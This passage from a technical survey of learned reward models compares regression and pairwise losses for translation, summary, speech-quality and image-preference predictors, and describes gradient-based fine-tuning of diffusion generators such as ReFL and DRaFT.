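They translated German subtitles of TED talks into English with two systems, one general and one adapted to talks. They then picked 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but clearly different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 compared them in pairs, with the option of stating no preference. Some items appeared twice to check whether raters were consistent with themselves. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

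| | Ratings | Ratings, standardised for each rater | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with one another | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| With one another, most self-consistent raters only | – | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| With one another, without the most disputed items | – | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Raters seemed more consistent with themselves when they compared outputs than when they rated them, but there were so few raters that the difference could be due to chance. Standardising the ratings brought them closer together. Comparisons have no scale to correct, so it is harder to adjust for a rater with unusual standards.

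The students said they struggled to weigh one kind of error against another when rating, especially in long sentences with a single serious mistake. When comparing, they had trouble with pairs that were similar or equally bad.

### LSTMs and a convolution for translations

The reward model takes the German sentence and its English translation as input. It splits both into tokens, up to 100 per sentence, and represents each token by a fixed vector of 500 numbers. Ten more numbers mark whether the token is a fragment of a longer word, because poor translations sometimes join fragments into words that don't exist.

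One bidirectional LSTM processes the German and another the English. At each position, the network joins the two LSTMs' outputs into one vector. Convolutional filters then slide along the resulting sequence of vectors. There are 50 filters of each width from 2 to 15 positions, 700 in all. Max-pooling keeps each filter's largest output across the sentence, and the last layer combines these 700 numbers into a score.

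Max-pooling gives every sentence the same number of features, whatever its length. But it keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a second mistake of the same kind may not change the score.

To keep this network from memorising the 800 translations, Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 examples without human labels. They took 10,000 general sentences, produced nine translations of each, and scored every translation by its BLEU overlap with a reference. Each training batch had an 80% chance of coming from these automatic examples. The team did not report a reward model trained on the automatic scores alone, so we can't tell how much the students' ratings contributed.

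### A test against edits instead of ratings

Kreutzer and colleagues tested the reward model on 1,314 new translations by comparing its scores with translation error rate (TER) rather than with held-out human ratings. TER is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a human reference, divided by the length of the reference. Lower TER means a better translation, so a good reward model's scores correlate negatively with it. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

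| Source of the labels | Regression on ratings | Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Students | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Most self-consistent students | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Sentence-level BLEU | −0.26 | −0.13 |

These figures are a poor measure of agreement with people. A sentence usually has many good translations, and TER penalises those that differ from the reference. The students never saw the reference, so even perfect predictions of their ratings might have correlated only modestly with TER.

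The last row comes from networks trained on automatic scores for the same translations. Those scores contain no human inconsistency, yet the regression model's correlation improved only from −0.22 to −0.26. Unreliable raters were therefore not the main reason for the weak results. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected overfitting to the small training set.

The automatic comparisons are also less informative than they appear. The team used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each pair of BLEU scores into a target probability. Sentence-level BLEU runs from 0 to 1, so even a translation scoring 1 paired with one scoring 0 has a target of only σ(1) = 0.73. Scores of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.55. For human comparisons, the target was the share of raters who preferred each translation, which can range from 0 to 1.

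### Better translations by automatic measures

Kreutzer and colleagues then used the reward model to adapt their general translation system to TED talks. The system sampled five translations of each German sentence, and the reward model scored them. The team restricted sampling to translations to which the system already gave a high probability, to avoid text unlike the reward model's training data. Christiano's team had addressed the same problem in games by collecting new labels during training, but Kreutzer's team used a fixed set of labels.

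| Source of the reward | BLEU on talks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 |
| The students' ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on automatic scores | 28.2 |
| Automatic score against a reference for every new translation | 32.5 |

The reward model trained on ratings added 1.1 BLEU points, a fifth of the 5.5 points that a reference for every sentence would have added. Using only the eight most self-consistent raters did not raise BLEU further. People did not judge whether the new translations were better, so the evidence for this reward model comes only from automatic metrics.

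### Three ways to encode an article and its summary

The tests of summaries relied more on human ratings. Developers had been training summarisers on ROUGE, which counts how many words or phrases of a human-written reference summary also appear in the new one. Böhm and colleagues first checked how well ROUGE matched people's opinions, using an existing collection of 500 news articles, each with four summaries written by software and one by a person. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each summary as −1, 0 or 1, and the average of their ratings was the human score.

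ROUGE-1, which counts single words, had a Spearman correlation of only 0.290 with the human scores. The best of the twelve reference-based measures in the study reached 0.329.

The reward model needs no reference. It turns the article and the summary into vectors, joins them, and passes the result through a small network with one hidden layer. Böhm and colleagues tried three encoders:

- **CNN-LSTM.** Convolutional filters that span 1 to 10 words turn each sentence into a vector. An LSTM then reads the sentence vectors, starting from the last sentence.
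- **Power-means LSTM.** A fixed formula, rather than a trained network, turns the word vectors of a sentence into a sentence vector, and an LSTM reads the results.
- **BERT.** This transformer had already learned from a large amount of text by filling in hidden words and predicting whether one sentence follows another. Each token can draw on the words before and after it.

The power mean of n numbers is ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p). At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the largest number. The encoder takes power means across the words in a sentence, separately for each dimension of the word vectors. It then concatenates the results for p = 1, p = 2, p → −∞ (the minimum) and p → +∞ (the maximum) into a vector that does not depend on word order.

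BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the team moved a window along longer articles. They froze BERT's weights because 2,500 summaries seemed too few to retrain it and the windows made retraining computationally demanding. They used the ratings to train only the small network on top.

### The encoder and the scorer together

Böhm and colleagues also built a second scorer with a simple idea of quality behind it: a good summary resembles the article and does not repeat itself. It compares sentence vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is

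R = 0.85 × (average cosine between summary sentences and article sentences) − 0.15 × (average squared cosine between pairs of summary sentences)

The team used five-fold cross-validation, training five times and testing each time on a different fifth of the summaries. The table gives average Spearman correlations with the human scores.

| Scorer | Encoder | Regression | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
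| Small network | CNN-LSTM | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Small network | Power-means LSTM | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| Small network | BERT, frozen | 0.487 | 0.505 |
| Similarity formula | CNN | 0.340 | 0.396 |
| Similarity formula | Power means | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| Similarity formula | BERT, frozen | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| ROUGE-1, for comparison | – | 0.290 | 0.290 |

BERT performed far better than the other encoders with the small network on top. With the similarity formula, BERT came last under both losses, while the convolutional encoder came first under the Bradley-Terry loss and power means came first under regression. Pretraining was therefore not enough without a scorer that could use what the encoder had learned.

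A likely reason is that BERT's training does not make the cosine between two sentence vectors a good measure of shared meaning. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) scored summaries of several articles by the cosine between the summary's vector and the articles' vector. On two datasets, the Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.07 and 0.10 with ordinary BERT, and 0.27 and 0.32 with Sentence-BERT, a version trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. Böhm's model did not depend on the cosine, because its small network could weight each number in BERT's vectors separately. The convolutional encoder's filters were trained together with the similarity formula, so they could adapt to it.

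Reinforcement learning depends most on the reward model's ability to identify the best outputs. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-1 picked as good, 39% met this standard, compared with 56% for the best BERT model. The BERT model also found 61% of all the good summaries, against 43% for ROUGE-1.

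### Readers preferred the summaries trained on the learned reward

Böhm and colleagues used the scores of their best BERT model to train two summarisers and asked people to rate the results from 1 to 3. Five readers rated systems that copy sentences from the article, based on their summaries of 30 articles. Three readers rated a system that also rewrites the sentences, based on its summaries of 20 articles.

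| Type of summary | System | Reward used in training | ROUGE-1 | Readers' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences | NeuralTD | Learned | 39.6 | 2.52 |
| Copied sentences | Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| Copied sentences | ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 |
| Rewritten sentences | ExtAbsRL | Learned | 39.2 | 2.20 |
| Rewritten sentences | ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 |

In both groups, ROUGE ranked the systems in the opposite order from the readers. Length explains part of this, because ExtAbsRL copied longer summaries than the other systems and longer summaries tend to score higher on ROUGE. ExtAbsRL also repeated sentences more often, which readers disliked.

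The systems that copied sentences differed in much more than the reward. NeuralTD trained separately on every article and received a bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences, which often contain the main news. The comparison of rewritten summaries is fairer because both versions used the same system. Readers preferred the version with the learned reward for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version for 15%. But the team limited the learned-reward summaries to 1.2 times the length of the reference, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. The number of articles and readers was also small.

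### Summaries of several articles

The reward model was trained on summaries of single news articles. Gao, who had also worked on the model, and colleagues tested it on summaries of ten articles at once. Its Spearman correlation with human scores fell to −0.001 on one dataset and 0.043 on the other. A simple comparison of how often each word appears in the summary and in the articles reached 0.33 and 0.39 on the same datasets.

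The texts were longer and came from several sources, and the human scores now measured how much of the important content a summary covered rather than its overall quality, so the test can't show which change made the model perform worse. Böhm and colleagues argued that a reward function, unlike a general measure of quality, can be specific to one task, and they had not claimed that their model would work on other kinds of summary. But a developer who reuses a reward model on a new task needs new human judgements to find out whether it still works.

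### Frozen and retrained encoders on human translation scores

Böhm's results don't show whether BERT would have done better if its weights had also been trained on the ratings. Two studies from the same year help answer this. Both trained networks to predict human scores for translations and tested them on the same 3,920 translations into English, from the 2017 round of a yearly competition for translation metrics. These networks compare a translation with a reference, so they are easier to train than a reward model that has no reference.

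*Machine Translation Evaluation with BERT Regressor* (Shimanaka, Kajiwara and Komachi, 2019) compared several pretrained encoders, using about 4,800 scored translations for training. *Putting Evaluation in Context* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2019) used LSTMs trained on top of frozen word vectors that depended on the surrounding sentence. Its smaller training set had 3,360 translations with averaged scores, and its larger one had about 125,000, most of them rated by one person each. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human scores across seven languages.

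| Network | Study | Small training set | Large training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of simple word vectors | Shimanaka | 0.527 | – |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Mathur | 0.610 | 0.682 |
| ESIM, a larger LSTM network with attention | Mathur | 0.632 | 0.746 |
| Quick Thought, a pretrained sentence encoder, frozen | Shimanaka | 0.660 | – |
| BERT, frozen, translation and reference encoded separately | Shimanaka | 0.669 | – |
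| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | Mathur | 0.680 | 0.749 |
| BERT, frozen, translation and reference encoded together | Shimanaka | 0.687 | – |
| BERT, retrained on the human scores | Shimanaka | 0.788 | – |

Retraining BERT raised the correlation by 0.10, much more than encoding the two sentences together did. This took fewer than 5,000 scored translations, so retraining might have helped Böhm's team too. Their task was harder, though, because news articles are much longer than sentences and each score averaged only five coarse ratings.

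Attention helped the LSTMs on both training sets. It lets each word in the translation draw on the words in the reference that resemble it most, and vice versa, before the network forms a vector for the whole sentence. The size of the network mattered less than the amount of data. On the small set, ESIM did worse than the simpler LSTM with attention, but on the large set the two performed almost equally well.

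Mathur and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no human scores. For each word in the reference, it takes the highest cosine between that word's BERT vector and the vector of any word in the translation, then averages these values. Its result, 0.689, was higher than any of their networks achieved when trained on the small set. Cosines between BERT vectors can thus be useful for matching individual words, even though they did badly for whole sentences in the summary studies.

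The same study tested whether it is better to collect more ratings per translation or to rate more translations. With 3,360 translations, ESIM reached 0.64 when the training scores were averages of many raters and 0.57 when each came from one. But for the same total number of judgements, rating new translations once each helped more than rating the same translations again. Böhm's data had five workers rate every summary, so this result suggests that 12,500 summaries with one rating each might have trained a better reward model for the same effort. Each test score in the competition data, however, was the average of at least 15 reliable raters, because errors in test scores would hide real differences between models.

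### Why the two teams disagreed about ratings and comparisons

The results disagree mostly because the comparisons came from different sources. Kreutzer and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons separately, used a different number of raters for each, and gathered fewer comparisons than ratings. Any of these differences, or the loss function, could explain why regression did better.

Böhm and colleagues derived comparisons from the averaged ratings instead of asking people to compare summaries. For any two summaries of the same article, they recorded which had the higher average. Each article had five summaries, which make ten pairs, so 500 articles gave up to 5,000 comparisons from 2,500 ratings. Pairs with equal averages added nothing to the loss. Both reward models therefore learned from the same human judgements and differed only in their loss.

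Under these conditions, the Bradley-Terry loss gave a higher Spearman correlation for all six combinations of encoder and scorer, by 0.007 to 0.059. The comparisons contained only part of the information in the ratings, since averages of 0.6 and 0.4 produce the same label as averages of 1 and −1. In the close case, if one worker changed a rating from 1 to −1, the 0.6 would fall to 0.2 and the label would reverse.

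The Bradley-Terry loss probably did better because it only concerns the order of summaries for the same article, while regression must also predict which articles tend to have highly rated summaries. Spearman correlation also depends on order. On Pearson correlation, which depends on the actual score values, the Bradley-Terry loss did better in only four of the six cases. Mathur and colleagues' regression model did well on Pearson correlation but had mixed results on tests made up of preferences, and they suggested that a loss on pairs might fix this.

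The two studies answer different questions. Böhm's result favours a pairwise loss when a developer already has ratings of several outputs for the same input, but it is not evidence that people should compare outputs instead of rating them. Kreutzer's result is some evidence against asking for comparisons, though it rests on only a few hundred pairs and was evaluated with TER. Wang and colleagues later collected both kinds of judgement for the same answers and found little difference between them for a large language model.

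Most later translation measures still learned by regression on single ratings, but some turned ratings into pairs, as Böhm's team had done. *COMET* (2020), a widely used family of measures, includes one model that predicts human scores by regression and another that learns from rankings derived from such scores.

Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, retrained the multilingual encoder XLM-R on derived pairs and compared it with a COMET model that used regression on the same encoder. The pairwise model was better at ranking whole translation systems, by about three percentage points, and slightly better on individual translations (55.4% against 54.5%). To restore some of the lost information, they subtracted the difference between the two human ratings, m, inside the loss:

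L = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

A clearly better translation must then outscore the other by a wider margin. In a test on a two-billion-parameter language model, adding this margin slightly improved accuracy on individual translations but lowered it on whole translation systems.

Adding a penalty on scores above 3 or below −3 mattered far more, raising average accuracy from 65.9% to 72.9%. With the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the language model's scores had drifted upwards to an average of 17, with a wide spread, and the penalty brought them back. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so nothing in it keeps the average score in place. Tan and Monz say the scores drift because raising them all lowers the loss, but that can't be right, since raising them all doesn't change the gap.

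The closest match to Böhm's test is *PEAR* (2026), which keeps the size of each difference. Its network reads the source sentence and two translations together and predicts the human rating of A minus that of B. The loss has two parts:

L = H(d(A, B) − (rating(A) − rating(B))) + λ (d(A, B) + d(B, A))²

Here d is the predicted difference, H is a version of the squared error that grows more slowly for large errors, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero when swapping the two translations changes only the sign of the prediction.

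With the same encoder, the same training data and 560 million parameters each, the pairwise network scored 69.4 on a combined measure of agreement with human scores, and a network that rated one translation at a time scored 68.6. With 3.5 billion parameters, the scores were 69.8 and 69.0, so the smaller pairwise network beat the larger single-translation one. *PEAR* both reads the two translations together and trains on differences, so the advantage may come from the first change as well as the second.

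Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of the policy's outputs, which takes more computation when the reward model reads translations in pairs. Comparing every pair among 100 translations takes 4,950 predictions, while scoring them one at a time takes 100. Comparing each translation with one fixed translation avoids most of the extra predictions. In *PEAR*, this method ranked translation systems about as well as comparing every pair did, even when the fixed translation came from a poor system.

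## Predicting listeners' and viewers' judgements of speech and images

Researchers usually ask people to rate speech on a scale and to compare images in pairs. Most predictors of speech quality therefore learn by regression, while most predictors of image preference use the Bradley-Terry loss. In both fields, as with translations and summaries, large pretrained encoders have replaced small networks. Unlike text generators, sound and image generators can also be trained by backpropagating the gradient of the reward model's score into them.

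### MOSNet

In a standard listening test, several people rate each recording from 1 to 5, and the average is its mean opinion score (MOS). In *MOSNet*, Lo, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict this score for voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like a different speaker. Their data came from a 2018 competition, where listeners had given 82,304 naturalness ratings to 20,580 utterances, or about four each. They used 13,580 utterances for training and 4,000 for testing.

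The input is a spectrogram, a table of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It has 257 numbers for every 32-millisecond frame, and a new frame starts every 16 milliseconds. Lo and colleagues compared a bidirectional LSTM, a 12-layer convolutional network, and a combination that feeds the convolutional network's output to an LSTM. Each unit in the last convolutional layer covers 25 frames, or about 0.4 seconds.

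All three networks give every frame a score r(t), and the average of these scores, r, is the prediction for the utterance. The loss for an utterance with T frames is

L = (MOS − r)² + (1/T) Σ (MOS − r(t))²

The second term uses the utterance's score as the target for every frame. It equals (MOS − r)² plus the variance of the frame scores, so it discourages scores that vary widely across frames. Without this term, the combined network's Pearson correlation with listeners' scores fell from 0.642 to 0.560.

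The table gives Pearson correlations for single utterances and for the average scores of voice-conversion systems. Each network's results are for the batch size that worked best on single utterances.

| Predictor | Per utterance | Per system |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.511 | 0.826 |
| Convolutional network | 0.638 | 0.945 |
| Convolutional network and LSTM | 0.642 | 0.957 |
| Half of the listeners | 0.805 | 0.994 |

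Adding an LSTM to the convolutional network hardly helped, and at the smallest batch size it lowered the utterance correlation from 0.638 to 0.584. Short stretches of sound therefore contained most of what these networks learned about naturalness.

For the last row, Lo and colleagues repeatedly drew half of the listeners at random and compared their average ratings with those of all listeners. Each half's ratings also count in the full average, so two separate groups of listeners would agree less. For about half of the utterances, the ratings had a standard deviation above 1, which is large on a five-point scale.

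The network's predictions mostly stayed between 1.5 and 3.5, even for utterances that listeners rated much higher or lower. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict values near the average when it can't predict ratings accurately.

### Why whole systems are easier to score

Suppose listeners rate four utterances from each of three systems, and a network predicts their scores.

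| System | Listeners' scores | Predicted scores | Average of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 3 and 3 |
| C | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 4 and 4 |

Within each system, the predictions are unrelated to the listeners' scores. The network gives a high score to one of the two utterances that listeners preferred and a low score to the other. Across all 12 utterances, the Pearson correlation is 0.4, entirely because of differences between the systems. Averaging cancels the errors within each system, so the correlation between the systems' average predicted scores and average listener scores is 1.

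Errors cancel less completely in real data, but averaging over more utterances still reduces them, along with the noise in the ratings. Averaging does not remove an error that shifts the scores of all a system's utterances in the same direction.

A network like this could rank finished systems but would be useless for training one. Reinforcement learning compares outputs from a single system, so a high correlation with human scores per system is weak evidence that a predictor would make a good reward model. Even the correlation per utterance can overstate how well a predictor compares outputs from one system, because it includes the differences between systems.

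### Encoders pretrained on speech

MOSNet learned about speech only from rated recordings. Self-supervised speech models first learn from large amounts of unrated speech, for example by predicting hidden stretches from the surrounding sound. In *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021) took several such models, averaged each model's output vectors over time, added one linear layer, and retrained them on ratings.

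The ratings came from a listening test of 7,106 samples from 187 systems, with eight ratings per sample. Pearson correlations on held-out samples were as follows.

| Network | Per utterance | Per system |
|---|---|---|
| MOSNet, trained on these ratings only | 0.304 | 0.239 |
| MOSNet, trained on the 2018 ratings and then on these | 0.715 | 0.852 |
| The same, with altered copies of the recordings added | 0.796 | 0.905 |
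| HuBERT, 316 million parameters | 0.696 | 0.812 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 95 million parameters | 0.868 | 0.938 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 317 million parameters | 0.868 | 0.948 |

The two wav2vec 2.0 models did best, and the larger one did no better than the smaller on single utterances. The large HuBERT model did worse than a well-trained MOSNet, so size and pretraining alone did not ensure accurate predictions.

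Cooper and colleagues also tried the networks on other listening tests. On Chinese speech, the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 without further training. Its mean squared error was 3.67, so its predictions were typically off by almost two points on the five-point scale. After training on a third of the Chinese ratings, the correlation rose to 0.84 and the error fell to 0.36. Much of the difference between listening tests is in how people use the scale, and a small sample of new ratings can correct for it.

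Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *UTMOS*, built on the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model for a competition called the VoiceMOS Challenge. They added a vector for each listener, so that the network could learn who rates strictly, and a "mean listener" for predicting the average score. They also added a loss on pairs of utterances:

L = max(0, |(MOS₁ − MOS₂) − (r₁ − r₂)| − α)

This loss penalises errors in the predicted difference only when they exceed a margin α. Unlike a Bradley-Terry label derived from ratings, it keeps the size of the difference.

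On the main English test, removing any one of these additions changed the utterance-level Spearman correlation by at most 0.003. A version trained on the pair loss alone reached 0.880, compared with 0.881 for the full network. Listener vectors helped more on a Chinese test with only 136 rated clips from the organisers. Removing them there lowered the correlation from 0.871 to 0.825.

The final entry combined 17 of these networks with 48 simpler predictors, such as linear regressions and random forests, which used the averaged output of frozen speech models. The combination reached 0.896 on the English test, compared with 0.890 for one network alone and 0.885 for the simpler predictors without any retrained network. *SAMOS* (2024) describes a single-network version of UTMOS as widely used for scoring synthetic speech.

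Regression is common, but models can also predict scores by classification. *Selection of Layers from Self-supervised Learning Models for Predicting Mean-Opinion-Score of Speech* (2025) rounds scores to the nearest half point and trains the network to choose among the nine resulting classes.

### The challenges of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition extended the task to music and other sounds. In *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that one team's predictions for text-to-music systems had system-level Spearman correlations with the human ratings of 0.965 for musical quality and 0.902 for how well the music matched the prompt. Fourteen music experts supplied the 13,740 ratings. The best entry in each of the three tracks combined several models.

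The organisers returned to speech in 2026 and made the correlation per utterance their main measure. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one track in which six systems had cleaned up the same 840 noisy recordings. Listeners rated each result from 1 to 5 and compared every pair of results for the same recording on a scale from −3 to +3. The table shows the best Spearman correlations per item.

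| Judgement | Best correlation |
|---|---|
| Quality of cleaned-up speech, rated singly | 0.779 |
| Quality of cleaned-up speech, compared in pairs | 0.487 |
| Quality of emotional synthetic speech | 0.758 |
| Match with the intended emotion | 0.785 |

Single ratings cover recordings that differ in noise, speaker and language, and a network can use these differences to predict the score. Two versions of the same recording share most of these features, which probably explains why comparisons were harder to predict (0.487, against 0.779 for single ratings). In reinforcement learning, a reward model usually has to distinguish between several outputs for the same prompt, so 0.487 is a better guide to how useful these predictors would be.

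The team with the best result on comparisons subtracted one predicted rating from the other instead of training a separate model. Across the entries, predictions of which version listeners preferred became more accurate as the audible difference between the versions increased.

The recordings and listeners were different, so these figures don't show that predictors have become worse since 2022. The 2026 track on cleaned-up speech also had no training set, only a development set of 1,008 rated samples and 2,520 pairs.

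### From matching captions to predicting preferences

Preference models for images start from networks trained on images and their captions. CLIP, the most common of these, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The cosine between the vectors therefore measures how well an image matches a prompt. An image can match its prompt well and still be ugly, so CLIP predicts preference poorly without further training.

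For Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, retraining CLIP took less than an hour on eight processors. Their model, PickScore, keeps CLIP's structure:

r(prompt, image) = T × (text vector · image vector)

T is a multiplier that CLIP learned during its original training. If T is 100, cosines of 0.28 and 0.27 become scores of 28 and 27, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first image a 73% chance of being preferred. Without the multiplier, two scores could differ by at most 2, so no predicted chance could exceed 88%.

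The comparisons came from a free web app. Users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app replaced the rejected image with a new one. This produced 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. The loss is the cross-entropy minus a constant, and a tie puts half the weight on each image. Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to examples whose prompt appeared many times, so that a few popular prompts would not dominate.

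In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the judgements of paid annotators, who ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts. These rankings gave 136,892 pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss. The model encodes the prompt and image with BLIP, which lets the prompt's tokens attend to parts of the image before forming a single vector. A small network turns this vector into a score.

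With about 8,000 training prompts, BLIP reached 65.1% accuracy and CLIP reached 63.0%. BLIP did as well with 1,000 prompts as CLIP did with 8,000. The network overfitted quickly, and freezing 70% of its transformer layers gave the best results.

The Human Preference Score (HPS) series shows the effect of more data and a larger encoder. The first version was trained on about 25,000 choices by Discord users. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 comparisons from 57 contractors and used 645,090 of them for training, in which they retrained the upper layers of CLIP. The images came from nine generators and a collection of photographs, whereas earlier datasets had relied mainly on one family of generators. Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts, because strings of contradictory style words confused annotators.

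### Uncertain scores in HPSv3

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that also accepts images, and trained it on 1.17 million comparisons. The images included high-quality photographs and the output of new generators. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for pairs taken from users' choices on the image service Midjourney. The training set included only pairs on which the annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence.

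HPSv3 predicts two numbers for each image, a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. It treats the score as a random draw from a bell curve and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over all possible draws:

P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(r(A) − r(B)), with r(A) ~ N(μ(A), s(A)) and r(B) ~ N(μ(B), s(B))

Suppose image A's mean score is 2 points above image B's. With no uncertainty in the scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. If both scores have a standard deviation of 2, it falls to about 73%. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is about 1.3 instead of 2.1, so a surprising label adds less to the loss when the network's scores are uncertain. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random also limited the effect of surprising labels, but it was the same for every pair.

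### Accuracy on one another's tests

Each team published a test set, and later teams ran older models on it. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The aesthetic predictor is an older model trained on ratings of how attractive an image is, and it does not use the prompt.

| Predictor | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPS v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not retrained | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 |
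| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 |
| HPS, original version | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 70.5 | 79.8 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | – | 83.3 |
| HPSv3 | – | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| One person predicting another's choice | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |

Scores in different columns are not comparable. In the HPS v2 test, two annotators agreed 62% of the time when the images came from two generators of similar quality, and 93% of the time when they came from a strong and a weak one. The test contains many pairs of the second, easier kind, which may be why the aesthetic predictor scored 76.8% on it without seeing the prompts.

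The Pick-a-Pic test gives half a point when either the user or the predictor, but not both, declares a tie. Always declaring a tie would therefore earn half a point for every pair with a winner and a full point for every tie. Kirstain and colleagues report a random baseline of 56.8%, so PickScore's 70.5% is closer to guessing than it would be on a two-choice test without ties, where guessing gives 50%.

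Pick-a-Pic calls PickScore's accuracy in predicting users' image preferences superhuman because it exceeds the human experts' 68.0% by 2.5 points. The experts were friends and colleagues of the research team, and they saw only the prompt and the images, while the users had made their choices with a particular picture in mind. The test also has only 500 examples, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about two points, so the lead could be due to chance.

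HPS v2 is also more accurate than a single annotator, at 83.3% against 78.1%. It learned from many people, so it can predict the typical choice better than one person with unusual tastes. A single annotator matched the group's average ranking 85.0% of the time, which is higher than the model's accuracy. Wu and colleagues chose their training settings by accuracy on this test set, so 83.3% is probably slightly too high.

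HPSv3 was 76.9% accurate on its own test set. Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% among their annotators and 59.9% for the HPS v2 data. But Wu and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed 78.1% of the time on the HPS v2 test set, so convergence must be a different measure from pairwise agreement, and we can't use it as a human benchmark for HPSv3's accuracy.

All these models give an image the same score regardless of who is viewing it. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits a separate reward to each of the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users and tests it on 50 held-out choices per user. Separate rewards could capture differences in taste that count as noise under a shared score.

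### Training an image generator with the reward's gradient

The simplest use of an image reward model is to generate many images and keep the one with the highest score. People preferred images selected with PickScore to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. But this multiplies the computation needed for each image, so developers also use the scores to change the generator.

Most of these generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of, say, 40 steps until an image appears. Every step is a differentiable function of the previous one and of the generator's weights θ. The reward model is differentiable with respect to the image, so the chain rule links its score to the generator's weights:

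∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂image × ∂image/∂θ

Xu and colleagues used this in a method called Reward Feedback Learning, or ReFL. Each update has five steps:

1. Take a prompt and random noise, and run the generator without recording gradients.
2. Stop at a random point among the last ten of the 40 steps, and run one step with gradients recorded.
3. Predict the finished image directly from that point, skipping the remaining steps.
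4. Score the predicted image with the frozen reward model.
5. Send the score's gradient back through the image and the recorded step, and change the generator's weights to raise the score.

Training used the last ten steps because earlier predictions were too blurred to judge. ImageReward gave every image a low score up to step 15, and it could reliably separate good images from bad ones only after step 30. Always using the last step made training unstable and gave bad results.

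All the methods used ImageReward's scores. Human raters compared the methods' results with those of the original generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, on 466 prompts from real users.

| Method | Use of the scores | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Gradient sent into the generator | 58.8% |
| Dataset filtering | Marks poor images in the training data | 55.2% |
| RAFT, one round | Trains on the generator's best-scoring images | 49.9% |
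| RAFT, three rounds | The same, repeated | 21.0% |
| Reward weighting | Gives high-scoring images more weight | 39.5% |

ReFL was the best of these methods, but the improvement was modest, and the comparison did not include reinforcement learning with a policy gradient.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which sends the gradient back through all the sampling steps. This requires storing or recomputing the intermediate results of every step. A variant called DRaFT-K needs less memory or computation because it uses only the last K steps. ReFL is a special case of the same general algorithm, differing only in where the gradient stops. According to the handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), DRaFT learns from substantially fewer samples when it uses a single step.

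AlignProp also treats the whole sampling process as differentiable. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a reward for showing exactly two objects, which AlignProp can train a generator to do reliably.

### Comparison with policy gradients

A policy gradient uses the score only as a multiplier, so it can't show which part of an image to change. Suppose a generator produces a single number, the brightness x = θ + ε, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Viewers like a brightness of 3, and the reward is −(x − 3)². If θ is currently 1, two samples might look like this:

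| Noise ε | Brightness x | Reward | Gradient through the reward | Policy-gradient update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −9 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 1 | −5 | 4 | 4 |

Both methods raise θ on average. But the policy gradient multiplies each reward by its noise, so the better sample on its own pushes θ the wrong way. Subtracting the average reward of −5 first, as many algorithms do, makes both updates 4 in this example.

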